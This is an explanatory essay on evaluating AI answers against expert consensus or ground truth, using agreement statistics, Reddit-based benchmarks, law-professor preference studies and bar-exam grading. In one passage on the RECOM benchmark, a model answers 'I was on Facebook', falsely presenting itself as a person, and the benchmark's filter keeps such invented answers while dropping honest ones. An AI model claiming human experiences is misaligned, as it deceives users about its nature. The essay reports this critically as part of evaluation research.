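# Scoring AI answers against consensus or against ground truth in expert fields

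## Agreement and correctness: what each measures

Researchers who test AI systems on questions in law, medicine or science need a standard to score the answers against. Often they use expert opinion, so that an answer counts as good if most of the graders approve of it. Sometimes they can use a standard that does not depend on the graders, such as a proof, a tissue sample under a microscope or the wording of a statute. Opinion is usually cheaper and quicker to get, and much of the time the two standards give the same score. But they measure different things, and a recent result in mathematics is a case where they differed.

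The result concerns the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices, tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) remembers colleagues voicing "extreme confidence" in that value over the decades, and seeing no strong argument for it himself. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the matter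 to "a sense of how the world should be".

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is 9/4. In October, the company had published a method that reaches 9/4, and outside mathematicians have since re-proved that half. The November paper shows that no method can do better. OpenAI also wrote the proof that ω equals 9/4 in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), an outside rebuild of that formal proof passed two independent checkers.

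In 2025, a panel of complexity theorists would very likely have marked the answer "9/4" wrong. Careful graders would have written that nobody knew the answer, but the score sheet needed one, and experts expected 2. An AI system that answered 2 would therefore have received credit for a wrong answer.

### Consensus, ground truth and reference standards

A consensus is the answer or verdict that most or all members of a stated group of evaluators give. The group must be stated because complexity theorists may settle on one answer and undergraduates on another. Ground truth is the correct answer where something other than the evaluators' opinion determines it, such as a proof, a tissue test or a binding legal text. A reference standard is whatever a study scores answers against, which may be a consensus or ground truth. Agreement is how often evaluators give the same verdict, right or not. Accuracy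 is the share of answers or verdicts that match the ground truth. A study whose reference standard is a consensus can report how well an AI system matches that group, but this measures accuracy only if the group was right.

Machine learning researchers use the terms more loosely and regularly call consensus labels "ground truth". Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* examines one example. A team from Google, Stanford and Amazon asked people to tag 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions from a list of 28 categories. Five annotators read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. The team kept a label if at least two annotators had chosen it, so it labelled the comment "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

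The team then trained a language model on these labels. It scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false labels and missed ones, and it predicted the annotators' consensus better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski's explanation is that the model had, at best, learned the researchers' rule for combining labels. This is more convincing than the conclusion that the model reads emotions better than people do, which depends on taking the term "ground truth" literally.

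### Reliability and validity

Evaluators are reliable if they agree with each other, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. They can be reliable without being valid, just as two thermometers from one faulty batch can match to a tenth of a degree and both read three degrees high.

Human graders can behave in the same way. In the SummEval dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the two panels' scores are recorded separately. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found both panels reliable by ordinary standards. A single crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Yet the experts' average scores correlated with the crowd's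 at no more than 0.07 on any of the four qualities. The experts' scores varied with the system that had written the summary, while the crowd's varied mainly with the news article and hardly at all with the system.

So at least one of these panels was not measuring what its instructions described, and neither panel's internal agreement shows which. Narayanan avoids declaring the experts right. The difference between panels matters in practice when someone validates an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, by its "agreement with humans". The largest judge in the study correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd. Both ranges measure agreement with humans, so a paper that reports one without naming the panel omits what readers need to interpret it.

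Agreement also depends on whether evaluators are ranking models or scoring individual answers. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three AI judges score the output of 32 language models. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Sharing only the structure of a scoring rubric restored 62% of the total agreement, which suggests that much of the agreement came from the shared structure and less of it from independent judgments of quality.

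### Kappa, alpha and 100 legal answers

Raw agreement flatters graders who pass nearly everything, because they will match most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy for two raters, subtracts the matches that chance would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that two raters could achieve, so kappa is the fraction of it that they did achieve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that Pe comes from multiplying the rates at which the two raters use each verdict, then adding the products.

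Suppose two graders mark 100 answers to legal questions. They both pass 80, both fail 10, and disagree on the other 10, of which each grader passes 5. Their agreement is 0.90. Each grader passes 85 answers and fails 15, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, which many researchers would call substantial agreement.

Someone then checks the answers against the statute and finds that 20 of the 80 passed answers and all 10 failed answers are wrong. The graders' shared verdict was therefore correct on 60 passes and 10 fails, or 70 of 90 answers (78%). Kappa is still 0.61, and would be the same under any other reading of the statute, because the formula uses only the graders' verdicts. The table changes only the number of passed answers that are wrong; the graders' verdicts stay the same, and all 10 failed answers stay wrong.

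| Wrong answers among the 80 both passed | Accuracy of the agreed verdicts | Average error of the two graders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 78% | 25% | 0.61 |
| 60 | 33% | 65% | 0.61 |
| 80 | 11% | 85% | 0.61 |

Kappa changes with the mix of pass and fail verdicts. If the same graders had both passed 45 answers, both failed 45, and disagreed on the other 10, with each passing 5 that the other failed, their raw agreement would again be 0.90, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Comparing kappas across studies can therefore mislead even someone who only wants to know about reliability.

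Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) lists among its advantages that it works with any number of observers and any number of categories or scale values. On an ordered scale, it can also treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

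For *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored 43 answers from a chatbot for students' questions about university policy, rating correctness from 0 to 2. Alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, another measure for several raters, was 0.519 on the same scores because it treats neighbouring scores as full disagreement. The three raters gave identical scores to 55.8% of the answers. They agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.894, on whether answers were grounded in the source material. The paper takes the strong agreement as a sign that the human consensus is a stable reference for testing an AI judge. Alpha can support a claim of stability, though the figure for correctness is a little low for it. Alpha doesn't show whether the raters had the university's rules right, and checking that requires reading the rules.

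Agreement can also rise without anyone learning anything new about the material. SummEval's experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's first-round scores. Narayanan reports that their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. They may have corrected slips or deferred to each other, and either would produce the same rise.

### Why disagreement says more than agreement

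Agreement and disagreement between graders are not equally informative. Suppose two graders answer a set of questions, each with one right answer, and disagree on a share d of them. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be right, so at least one grader is wrong each time they disagree. Their two error rates therefore add up to at least d, and their average error rate is at least d/2.

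Nothing comparable holds for the questions on which they agree. There they are both right or both wrong, and the verdicts look identical in either case. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, a disagreement contains exactly one error, and the average error is

average error = s + d/2

where s is the share of questions on which both graders are wrong together. In the legal example d is 0.10 and s is 0.20, which gives 25%. From the verdicts alone, though, a reader learns only d. The hidden share s can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 − d, so when two graders agree on everything their error may be anything from 0 to 100%.

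Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, builds a general logic on this asymmetry, and a companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), applies it to AI judges. A user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program looks for a possible answer key under which every judge would meet it. If no such key exists, at least one judge must be below the minimum, and the alarm goes off without anyone looking up an answer. It raises no false alarms, provided the questions have right answers. But it does not go off when the judges all agree, even if they are wrong, and Corrada-Emmanuel says that logical consistency can never detect an error that everyone shares.

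The d/2 floor is easy to apply to published figures. Human experts who compared pairs of chatbot answers for MT-Bench, a widely used test of AI judges, agreed about 80% of the time. If each comparison had one right verdict, those experts were wrong on at least 10% of them on average. Corrada-Emmanuel wants papers that build answer keys from disagreeing experts to state the highest accuracy those experts could have had. This seems a modest request, since researchers already have the counts needed to calculate it.

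In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether AI models' replies allowed for what was missing. Four AI judges graded 200 replies, and pairs of judges agreed on 88% on average. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies and agreed on 74%, for a kappa of 0.47. Because the clinicians disagreed on 26%, the d/2 floor puts their average error at 13% or more, assuming each reply was either appropriate or not. Someone who chose a reference standard by agreement alone would have to prefer the AI judges. Yet of the 31 replies that all four judges called appropriate, the stricter clinician accepted 74% and the more lenient one 84%. Unanimous approval from the judges did not guarantee a clinician's approval, and as Afrasyab writes, "Panel agreement establishes reliability, not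 validity". Neither clinician is ground truth, so these figures do not prove the judges wrong.

A high disagreement rate can thus rule out a group as a source of correct answers, but a low rate is not enough to show that the group's answers are correct. Inferring correctness from agreement requires a further assumption about how the evaluators err. Majority voting, for instance, relies on the assumption that each evaluator is usually right and that they do not tend to make the same mistakes.

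The floor holds only if each item has a single right answer, and some material does not have one. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* argues that careful readers classify certain texts differently because the texts are ambiguous, and that their disagreement reflects a true property of the text. The comment about waiting since September is a likely example. Relief and gratitude are both sensible readings of it, so a formula that treated every mismatch between annotators as an error would count a valid reading as a mistake.

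### What there is to check against

Whether a consensus is worth using as a reference standard depends a good deal on what else is available. Sometimes anyone can check the truth directly. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a livestock competition in which hundreds of people had guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. People can retell the story as a triumph for crowds only because the ox was weighed. In a field like this, evaluators' opinions are at most a convenience, and a researcher can measure how accurate they are by checking a few of them against the truth.

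Formal proofs belong here too. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person still has the small job of reading the statement to check that it is the intended one. For the matrix result, the file containing the statement is short. As Maier describes it, the file counts each arithmetic operation as one unit, requires every output to match the true product exactly, and defines the exponent as the lower limit of the growth rates that methods can achieve.

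In other cases the truth exists but comes late or is hard to obtain. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis, but doctors will not perform one on every patient just to grade an AI's answers. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, had a definite value throughout the half-century in which nobody could prove it. By 2024 proofs had confined ω to the range from 2 to about 2.371. The true value was 2.25, but many specialists had gone beyond the proofs and agreed on one end of the range. A scorer in 2024 could have marked an answer of 2.5 wrong with complete confidence and left everything between the bounds unscored, which would have produced fewer marks but only correct ones.

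Communities also partly make some standards themselves. Kucharski points out that LIBOR, for years a benchmark interest rate in London, was an average of estimates that banks submitted, not a rate observed in the market. If the question was what LIBOR figure would be published, the banks' combined opinion was the correct answer by definition. But that figure was only evidence of what banks were really paying to borrow, and they could all have been wrong about it together. Law is somewhat similar, since legislatures and courts make the rules that an answer has to get right. Only some opinions count towards such a standard, however. Traders who disagreed with the published LIBOR figure did not change it, even if they agreed with one another.

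## Reddit replies as the standard for AI answers

Some questions have no ground truth, such as a statute or tissue sample, so an answer can only be compared with what other people say. Many appear on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, where users ask one another which Pop-Tart flavour a first-timer should try or what they would rename the Earth. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (February 2026), Krishnappa, Das and colleagues built a test for AI models, called RECOM, from a month of the forum's posts. The same five authors reworked the test in *RECOM* (June 2026), and the two papers give very different impressions of how closely AI answers match the community's.

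The authors collected 132,728 posts from September 2025, kept the 25,000 with the most comments, and picked 15,000 of those at random. Small open-weight models then answered each question in under 50 words. The authors dropped every question on which any model declined to answer or described itself as an AI. This left 11,515 questions for the four models in the February paper and 11,528 for the five in the June paper. The June paper used the direct replies to each question as its reference standard. The median question had 14 direct replies, but some very long threads raised the average to 56. All five June models had finished training at least nine months before the posts appeared, so they could not have memorised the replies.

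### Over 99% similarity to a single summary

For the February paper, the language model Llama-3.1-8B condensed the replies to each question into one short summary, which served as the reference. Llama was also one of the four models tested, which the authors acknowledge may have biased the results.

They compared answers with summaries in several ways, and two of the results looked contradictory. BLEU-1 measures the share of an answer's words that also occur in the reference, with a deduction for short answers. No model averaged more than 7.6%. Cosine similarity compares meanings, or tries to. An encoder, which is itself a language model, turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

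cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. All four models averaged between 99.1% and 99.5%. Krishnappa and colleagues concluded that the models expressed the community's meaning in almost entirely different words.

One of the February paper's own examples makes this hard to accept. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, a model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The answer is reasonable and on topic, but the summary of the replies mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, not Earhart. The similarity was still 99.52%, slightly above the best model's average. Another model, asked which words people say most at work, gave a bare list beginning "Hello, thanks, please" and scored 97.95% against a summary that described the replies in general terms. A score of 99% means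 little unless readers know what an unrelated text would score, and the paper does not report that.

### A floor made from wrong pairings

The June paper supplies one. The authors dropped the summaries, scored each answer against every individual reply, and then worked out how high an answer would score if it had nothing to do with the question. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers all the questions, and each answer gets a score against the replies to its own question.
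2. A program shuffles the answers so that every question receives the answer to a different one. Mathematicians call a shuffle that leaves nothing in its original place a derangement.
3. The same measure scores each misplaced answer against the replies it has landed among. Mistral-7B's new name for the Earth, "Globus Terra Prime", might end up next to a set of Pop-Tart recommendations.
4. The average of these mismatched scores is the floor. Only the part of a real score above the floor depends on having answered the right question.

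Shuffling changes only which question each answer is paired with. The texts are the same, so they are just as long and fluent.

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), an earlier study of Reddit answers, shows why such a check matters. The researchers took questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum for simple explanations, and scored answers with ROUGE-L, which rewards an answer for sharing words with a reference in the same order. An answer taken from a random, unrelated question scored 15.5, while a question-answering system scored 14.1. The researchers' own system also outscored the longest human answers, 24.4 to 21.2, yet people who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's only 14%.

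In the June RECOM paper, real answers had an average cosine similarity of about 29%, well above the 4.7% for mismatched ones. The paper used a different encoder from February's, trained to place related sentences close together and unrelated ones far apart, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Mistral-7B scored 99.5% in February and 28.6% in June, and the June score is more informative because it can be compared with the score for mismatched answers.

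Cohen's d measures the separation between two groups as the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones with a d of about 2.

BERTScore, another common measure, performed worse. It pairs each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. Its precision is the average closeness for the answer's words, its recall is the average for the reply's words, and F1 combines the two. Real answers had an F1 of 85% to 87%, but answers to the wrong question had 84%, so a high score doesn't show strong agreement with the community.

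The floor also weakens a result from February. A program that labels pairs of texts as contradictory, consistent or neutral had found contradictions between answers and summaries in under 7% of cases, and the authors took this as a sign that models rarely conflict with the human consensus. In June, the same program labelled 22% to 36% of the models' sentences contradictory when it compared them with individual replies. For mismatched answers, the figure was 24%. Since the rate hardly depends on whether the answer belongs to the question, it is a poor measure of conflict with the community.

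Clearing the floor set by mismatched answers is still a weak test. The authors call this separation "validity", a narrower meaning than measuring what one intends to measure, and they accept that it does not establish quality. If a thread asks for the largest planet and a model answers Saturn, the answer is wrong, but it would clear the floor easily because it is much closer to replies about Jupiter than a Pop-Tart recommendation would be.

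### Ranking the models, or ranking their length

Cosine similarity did not show which model was better, the usual purpose of a test like this, because all five models scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another. BERTScore precision did seem to rank them. The table gives the scores, the floor and the largest difference between any two models. MoverScore, in the last row, estimates how much the meanings in one text would have to shift to match the other, and it can be negative.

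| Measure | Range across the five models | Floor | Largest difference between two models (d) | Same difference after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 28.6% to 29.2% | 4.7% | under 0.1 | no real difference to adjust |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8% to 86.7% | 83.5% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3% to 86.6% | 84.3% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −2.1% to −0.8% | −6.7% | 0.37 | 0.34 |

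BERTScore precision ranked the models nearly in order of answer length, shortest first. Qwen2.5-7B came first with answers averaging 12 words, while Llama-3.1-8B and Granite3.1-Dense-8B tied for last with about 32. The measure used only each answer's score against the best-matching reply. Replies averaged about 19 words, and a short answer has a good chance of echoing one of them almost completely. To test whether length explained the ranking, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a single line relating score to word count across all the models' answers and compared how far above or below it each model's scores were. The largest difference between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09, so most of the ranking had come from length.

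According to the paper, either the measures miss real differences in quality or these five small models are about equally good at this. Three AI judges rated a sample of 1,000 questions, but they could hardly separate the models either, so their ratings don't show which explanation is right. The ratings do help show how well the answers reflected the replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partial overlap with the community's views, the real answers averaged between 2.9 and 3.2, which is a much more modest result than 99% similarity and probably nearer the truth.

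These threads also may not contain a consensus. For example, people do not converge on a new name for the Earth. Under the best-match rule, an answer that echoes a single joke or mistake scores as well as one that echoes the majority. Averaging over all the replies, as the authors did for cosine similarity, comes closer to measuring agreement with the group. Neither method considers votes, so a reply that thousands of readers endorsed counts the same as one that nobody noticed.

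### Taste and fact in the same forum

The authors do not present RECOM as a test of truth. In February they warned that models "could match popular but incorrect responses", and in June they wrote that "a popular opinion need not be correct". How much this matters depends on the question. If someone asks which Pop-Tart to try first, an answer that reflects what people like is a good one, and there is no further fact to get wrong.

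Fitting in with a community can also be a legitimate aim. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) trained language models to write replies that a given community tends to accept, judging acceptance from signals such as upvotes and reposts. The communities included support groups for eating disorders and Russian-language groups that document a conflict. When AI judges were asked which replies were more relevant and authentic, they preferred the trained model to an untrained one in 72% to 81% of comparisons. Gerard and Volkova point out that a question about weight loss calls for different responses in a medical forum and a peer support group, although the facts are the same. The community can therefore set the standard for tone and tact, but claims about what is safe to eat still need checking against medical knowledge. They also caution against reading acceptance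 as endorsement, because acceptance reflects whoever is most able or willing to take part.

People who reply may differ a lot from the community they seem to represent. Blenkinsop (2025), in *R/DoctorsUK (Sampling Bias in Action)*, compared a Reddit forum for British doctors with an official ballot on a pay deal in England. Of 230 commenters who said how they would vote, 26% said they would accept the deal, whereas 66% of about 45,800 voters in the ballot accepted it. The study covers a single issue, and nobody can confirm that the commenters were eligible to vote, or even doctors. Still, a model scored on how well it matched those comments would have done best by wrongly reporting that most voters would reject the deal. Earlier replies also influence later ones. Krishna and colleagues note that Reddit users can read the existing answers first and may want to add a different perspective,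 so counting replies is not equivalent to polling users.

RECOM includes questions where the typical human reply would be false coming from a model. One user asked which app or site people had been on just before opening Reddit, and Qwen2.5-7B answered, "I was on Facebook." This was false, but it looks like something a person would write, so it stayed in the test. The filter would have removed the question if any model had truthfully replied that it was an AI and did not browse websites, so an invented answer to this kind of question can score well, but an honest one is never scored.

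### Upvotes and accepted answers against outside checks

RECOM does not use votes, but many other datasets use them to identify good forum answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested that practice with specialists in seven fields. The specialists read two Reddit answers to the same question, one with many upvotes and one with fewer, and chose the better. Averaged across the fields, they preferred the answer with more upvotes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 80% in history and 77% in biology, but only 50% in physics and 40% in computing.

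The figures for single fields are uncertain because most rest on ten pairs of answers, and in law, chemistry and computing only one specialist judged them. The specialists were also stating preferences, which depended heavily on how easy an answer was to follow, so the study compares one group's opinion with another's. Its overall result still fits the authors' description of upvotes as "a noisy proxy to answer quality". In a second comparison, the specialists preferred answers from GPT-3, an early language model, to highly upvoted human answers 62% of the time. Scoring GPT-3 by its resemblance to the upvoted answers would have penalised it for differing from answers the specialists liked less.

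Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, allows a firmer check. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,429 answers containing security code in the Java programming language. The study compared the code with a fixed list of known weaknesses, such as outdated encryption or a program that trusts any website's certificate without verifying it. Votes do not affect whether code has these weaknesses. The study found that 45% of the answers were insecure. The share was also 45% among the 536 answers that the person asking had marked as accepted, so acceptance did not indicate whether an answer was secure. Insecure answers averaged 14 points in votes and secure ones 5, although that difference was not statistically significant.

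The age of the answers explains some of this. A few recommended methods that researchers broke only later, and older answers have had longer to collect votes. The study also looked only at code that appeared in more than one place on the site, so the 45% may not hold for Stack Overflow as a whole. But Fischer and colleagues also found that bad advice is popular for a simpler reason. A programmer whose connection fails with a certificate error wants the error to stop, and switching off the certificate check stops it, so the votes may have been a fairly accurate measure of whether the code ran.

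Even within one community, the person who asks a question and the people who vote on the answers often prefer different ones. According to *ColdRoute* (2018), a paper on finding the right person to answer a question, the accepted answer on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, is also the top-voted one in only about 70% of cases. For the rest, a researcher who builds an answer key from the forum has to decide whether the asker or the voters were the better judge.

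## Law professors and bar examiners as graders

Professionals are trained and examined, so their agreement ought to be better evidence than votes on a forum, where anyone can vote. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, go further and treat professional agreement as the standard itself. They argue that many legal questions have several defensible answers, and that experts share an unwritten standard for telling good answers from poor ones. If professors who judge separately keep choosing the same answers, that would suggest such a standard exists, and an AI system whose answers they prefer would meet it.

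### Which answer would you give a student?

The judges were 16 American contract law professors who all teach from the same casebook. They wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40, ten in each of four categories: facts about a case or statute, explanations of legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes, and policy. In one hypothetical, a seller offers a signed Sabrina Carpenter poster for $20 but says the buyer can accept only by having certain words written in the sky over the city. The buyer telegraphs an acceptance instead, and the question is whether they have a contract.

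Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending at most about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two of Google's AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could also consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers professors had supplied with their questions. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one in each pair they would rather give a student. They had to choose even if they saw no difference, and they could flag either answer as harmful to learning.

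The sixteen judges made 2,918 comparisons, and AI answers beat professors' answers in 75.33% of them. Every judge preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%. The professors flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers as harmful, although the rate for individual writers ranged from 1% to almost 40%. The professors' answers were probably worse because they worked fast. Three-minute answers are a fair imitation of office hours, as the study intended, but they are not the best a contracts professor can do.

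### Agreement above a minimum

A 75% win rate could reflect nothing more than a general liking for the way AI systems write. Salinas and colleagues therefore looked at how often professors who saw the same pair of answers chose the same one, using only comparisons between Gemini and a professor. Suppose K professors judge a pair and c of them choose Gemini. If we match each professor with every other, there are K(K − 1)/2 matches, and c(K − c) of them join two people who disagree. The observed agreement is the share of matches that are left:

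A = 1 − 2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

The researchers compare A with a minimum that depends only on p = c/K, the share of professors who chose Gemini:

L = |1 − 2p|

The authors intend L as the level of agreement expected if professors shared a liking for AI answers but otherwise followed private taste. When eight of ten professors choose Gemini, for example, A is 0.64 and L is 0.60. Observed agreement averaged about 0.77 on policy questions, 0.68 on facts about cases and statutes, and 0.65 on both doctrine and hypotheticals. Agreement tended to be well above the minimum, and the authors infer that the professors were applying "a tacit, but common, evaluation rubric".

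The comparison cannot support that inference, because both numbers come from the same vote. A little algebra shows that the gap between them is always

A − L = 2m(m − 1) / (K(K − 1))

where m is the number of professors in the minority. The gap can't be negative, and it grows as the professors become more divided. The table shows this for ten judges.

| Vote | Observed agreement (A) | Minimum (L) | Gap |
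|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 8–2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 7–3 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 6–4 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5–5 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

On this test, an evenly split panel counts as the strongest evidence of a shared standard, and a unanimous panel counts as no evidence at all. The study's 2,918 comparisons covered 754 different pairs of answers, about four judgments per pair. With four judges, a two–two tie is the only vote that raises agreement above the minimum.

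Chance agreement, the quantity that Cohen's kappa subtracts, is a better baseline. Two professors who each chose Gemini 76% of the time, regardless of the answers' content, would agree on 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24, or about 63% of pairs. Gemini's win rate varied slightly between categories, so the baseline ranges from 62% to 65%. Agreement on hypotheticals and on facts about cases was only about 3 percentage points above its baseline, which is weak evidence of agreement beyond chance because the published averages are approximate. The excess on policy questions was at least 12 points, which is stronger evidence.

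The professors agreed most on the questions without settled answers, which is a little odd. If they had agreed because they recognised correct law, they should have agreed most on the recall questions. Perhaps both answers to a recall question were usually right, so the professors chose between them by taste.

In another analysis, which gives firmer support, Salinas and colleagues found that a judge was more likely to prefer another professor's answer to the AI's when the rest of the panel also rated that professor's answers highly. Sixteen people with unrelated tastes would not produce this pattern, so the professors evidently shared some criterion, though the analysis does not identify it.

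### Length, style and correct law

A bias that judges share raises their agreement just as a shared standard does, and a preference for longer answers may be one such bias. The researchers tested which of seven text features predicted a win, and length was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had nearly twice the odds of winning, with the other features held equal. Answers that were easier to read, or that used more questions and other teaching prompts, tended to lose.

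The paper responds that style explains only part of the AI advantage. It uses the seven features alone to predict how often the AI would win, sorts the comparisons into ten groups by that prediction, and finds that the AI won more often than predicted. The difference was largest in the group where style favoured the AI least. The paper concludes that the content of the answers plausibly accounts for the rest of the advantage. The seven features do explain only part of it, but attributing the rest to content assumes that they capture everything about style that might sway a reader. A readability formula, for example, is a crude measure of how well an explanation flows.

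In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the professors' study, 51 practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. The researchers had instructed the AI model to write each piece at one of three levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two pieces chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time and agreed with the majority of their peers 66.2% of the time.

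However, the better pieces were usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker piece so that whichever piece had been longer was now shorter. The lawyers had originally preferred the better piece more often than guessing would predict, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of that excess was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better piece as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues point out that length may also be a legitimate part of quality, because covering edge cases takes more words. But they warn that graders can agree by relying on the same surface cues, which have little to do with quality.

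Nobody in the professors' study checked the preferred answers against the law. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, including one on whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Salinas and colleagues accept that answers to recall questions can be marked for accuracy, and a researcher could have marked those answers and counted how often the professors preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The study reports only preferences, and the AI advantage was about the same on questions with a clear answer as on the others.

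The harm flags come closest to a check on correctness, and they favour the AI. But a flag is also a professor's opinion. If all sixteen had the same misconception, perhaps from the casebook they share, none would have flagged it. The authors limit their claims to the standard held by this group, because sixteen of the sixty professors they invited took part and the most highly ranked law schools were over-represented.

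### Three examiners and one grading rule

Bar examiners have a written rule to apply, unlike contracts professors choosing between two answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 AI judges mark the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Five candidates had each answered three questions on partnership and company law. Each grader was given the question, the official answer, the Thai Bar Council's grading rule and the candidate's essay. The examiners did not practise together beforehand, because the researchers wanted to preserve any differences in how they read the rule.

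Under the rule, a grader marks each answer out of ten. The grader decides whether the candidate's conclusion matches the official answer and how good the reasoning is, then picks a mark from the corresponding band.

| Reasoning | Conclusion matches | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no band |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no band |

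The rule doesn't define "unusable" or "good". This mattered little for the ten essays on the first and third questions, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 both among the examiners and among three AI judges that the researchers studied more closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). On the five essays answering the second question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34, meaning they agreed less than they would have by chance, while the three AI judges' alpha was 0.68.

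The second question concerns a company that has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette has not yet published it. Two of the former directors order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The official answer is that the company must pay the seller, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects an outsider who dealt with the former directors in good faith. A candidate can reach that conclusion without naming Section 1023/1, and the grading rule doesn't specify how the omission should affect the score. One examiner could reasonably call the reasoning unusable and give it a 1, while another could call it good and give it a 7.

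That is what happened. The paper's abstract attributes the split to all five essays, but the detailed results show the missing citation in three of them, with these marks:

| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

On the first essay, A commented that the candidate had left out the decisive provision and deserved minimal credit. B wrote that the provision was implicit in the reasoning. All three examiners accepted the candidate's conclusions, including who had to pay for the refrigerators, and disagreed only about the mark. The Bar Council could settle the matter by adding a sentence to its rule. Until it does, both readings fit the text, and neither examiner can be shown to be wrong.

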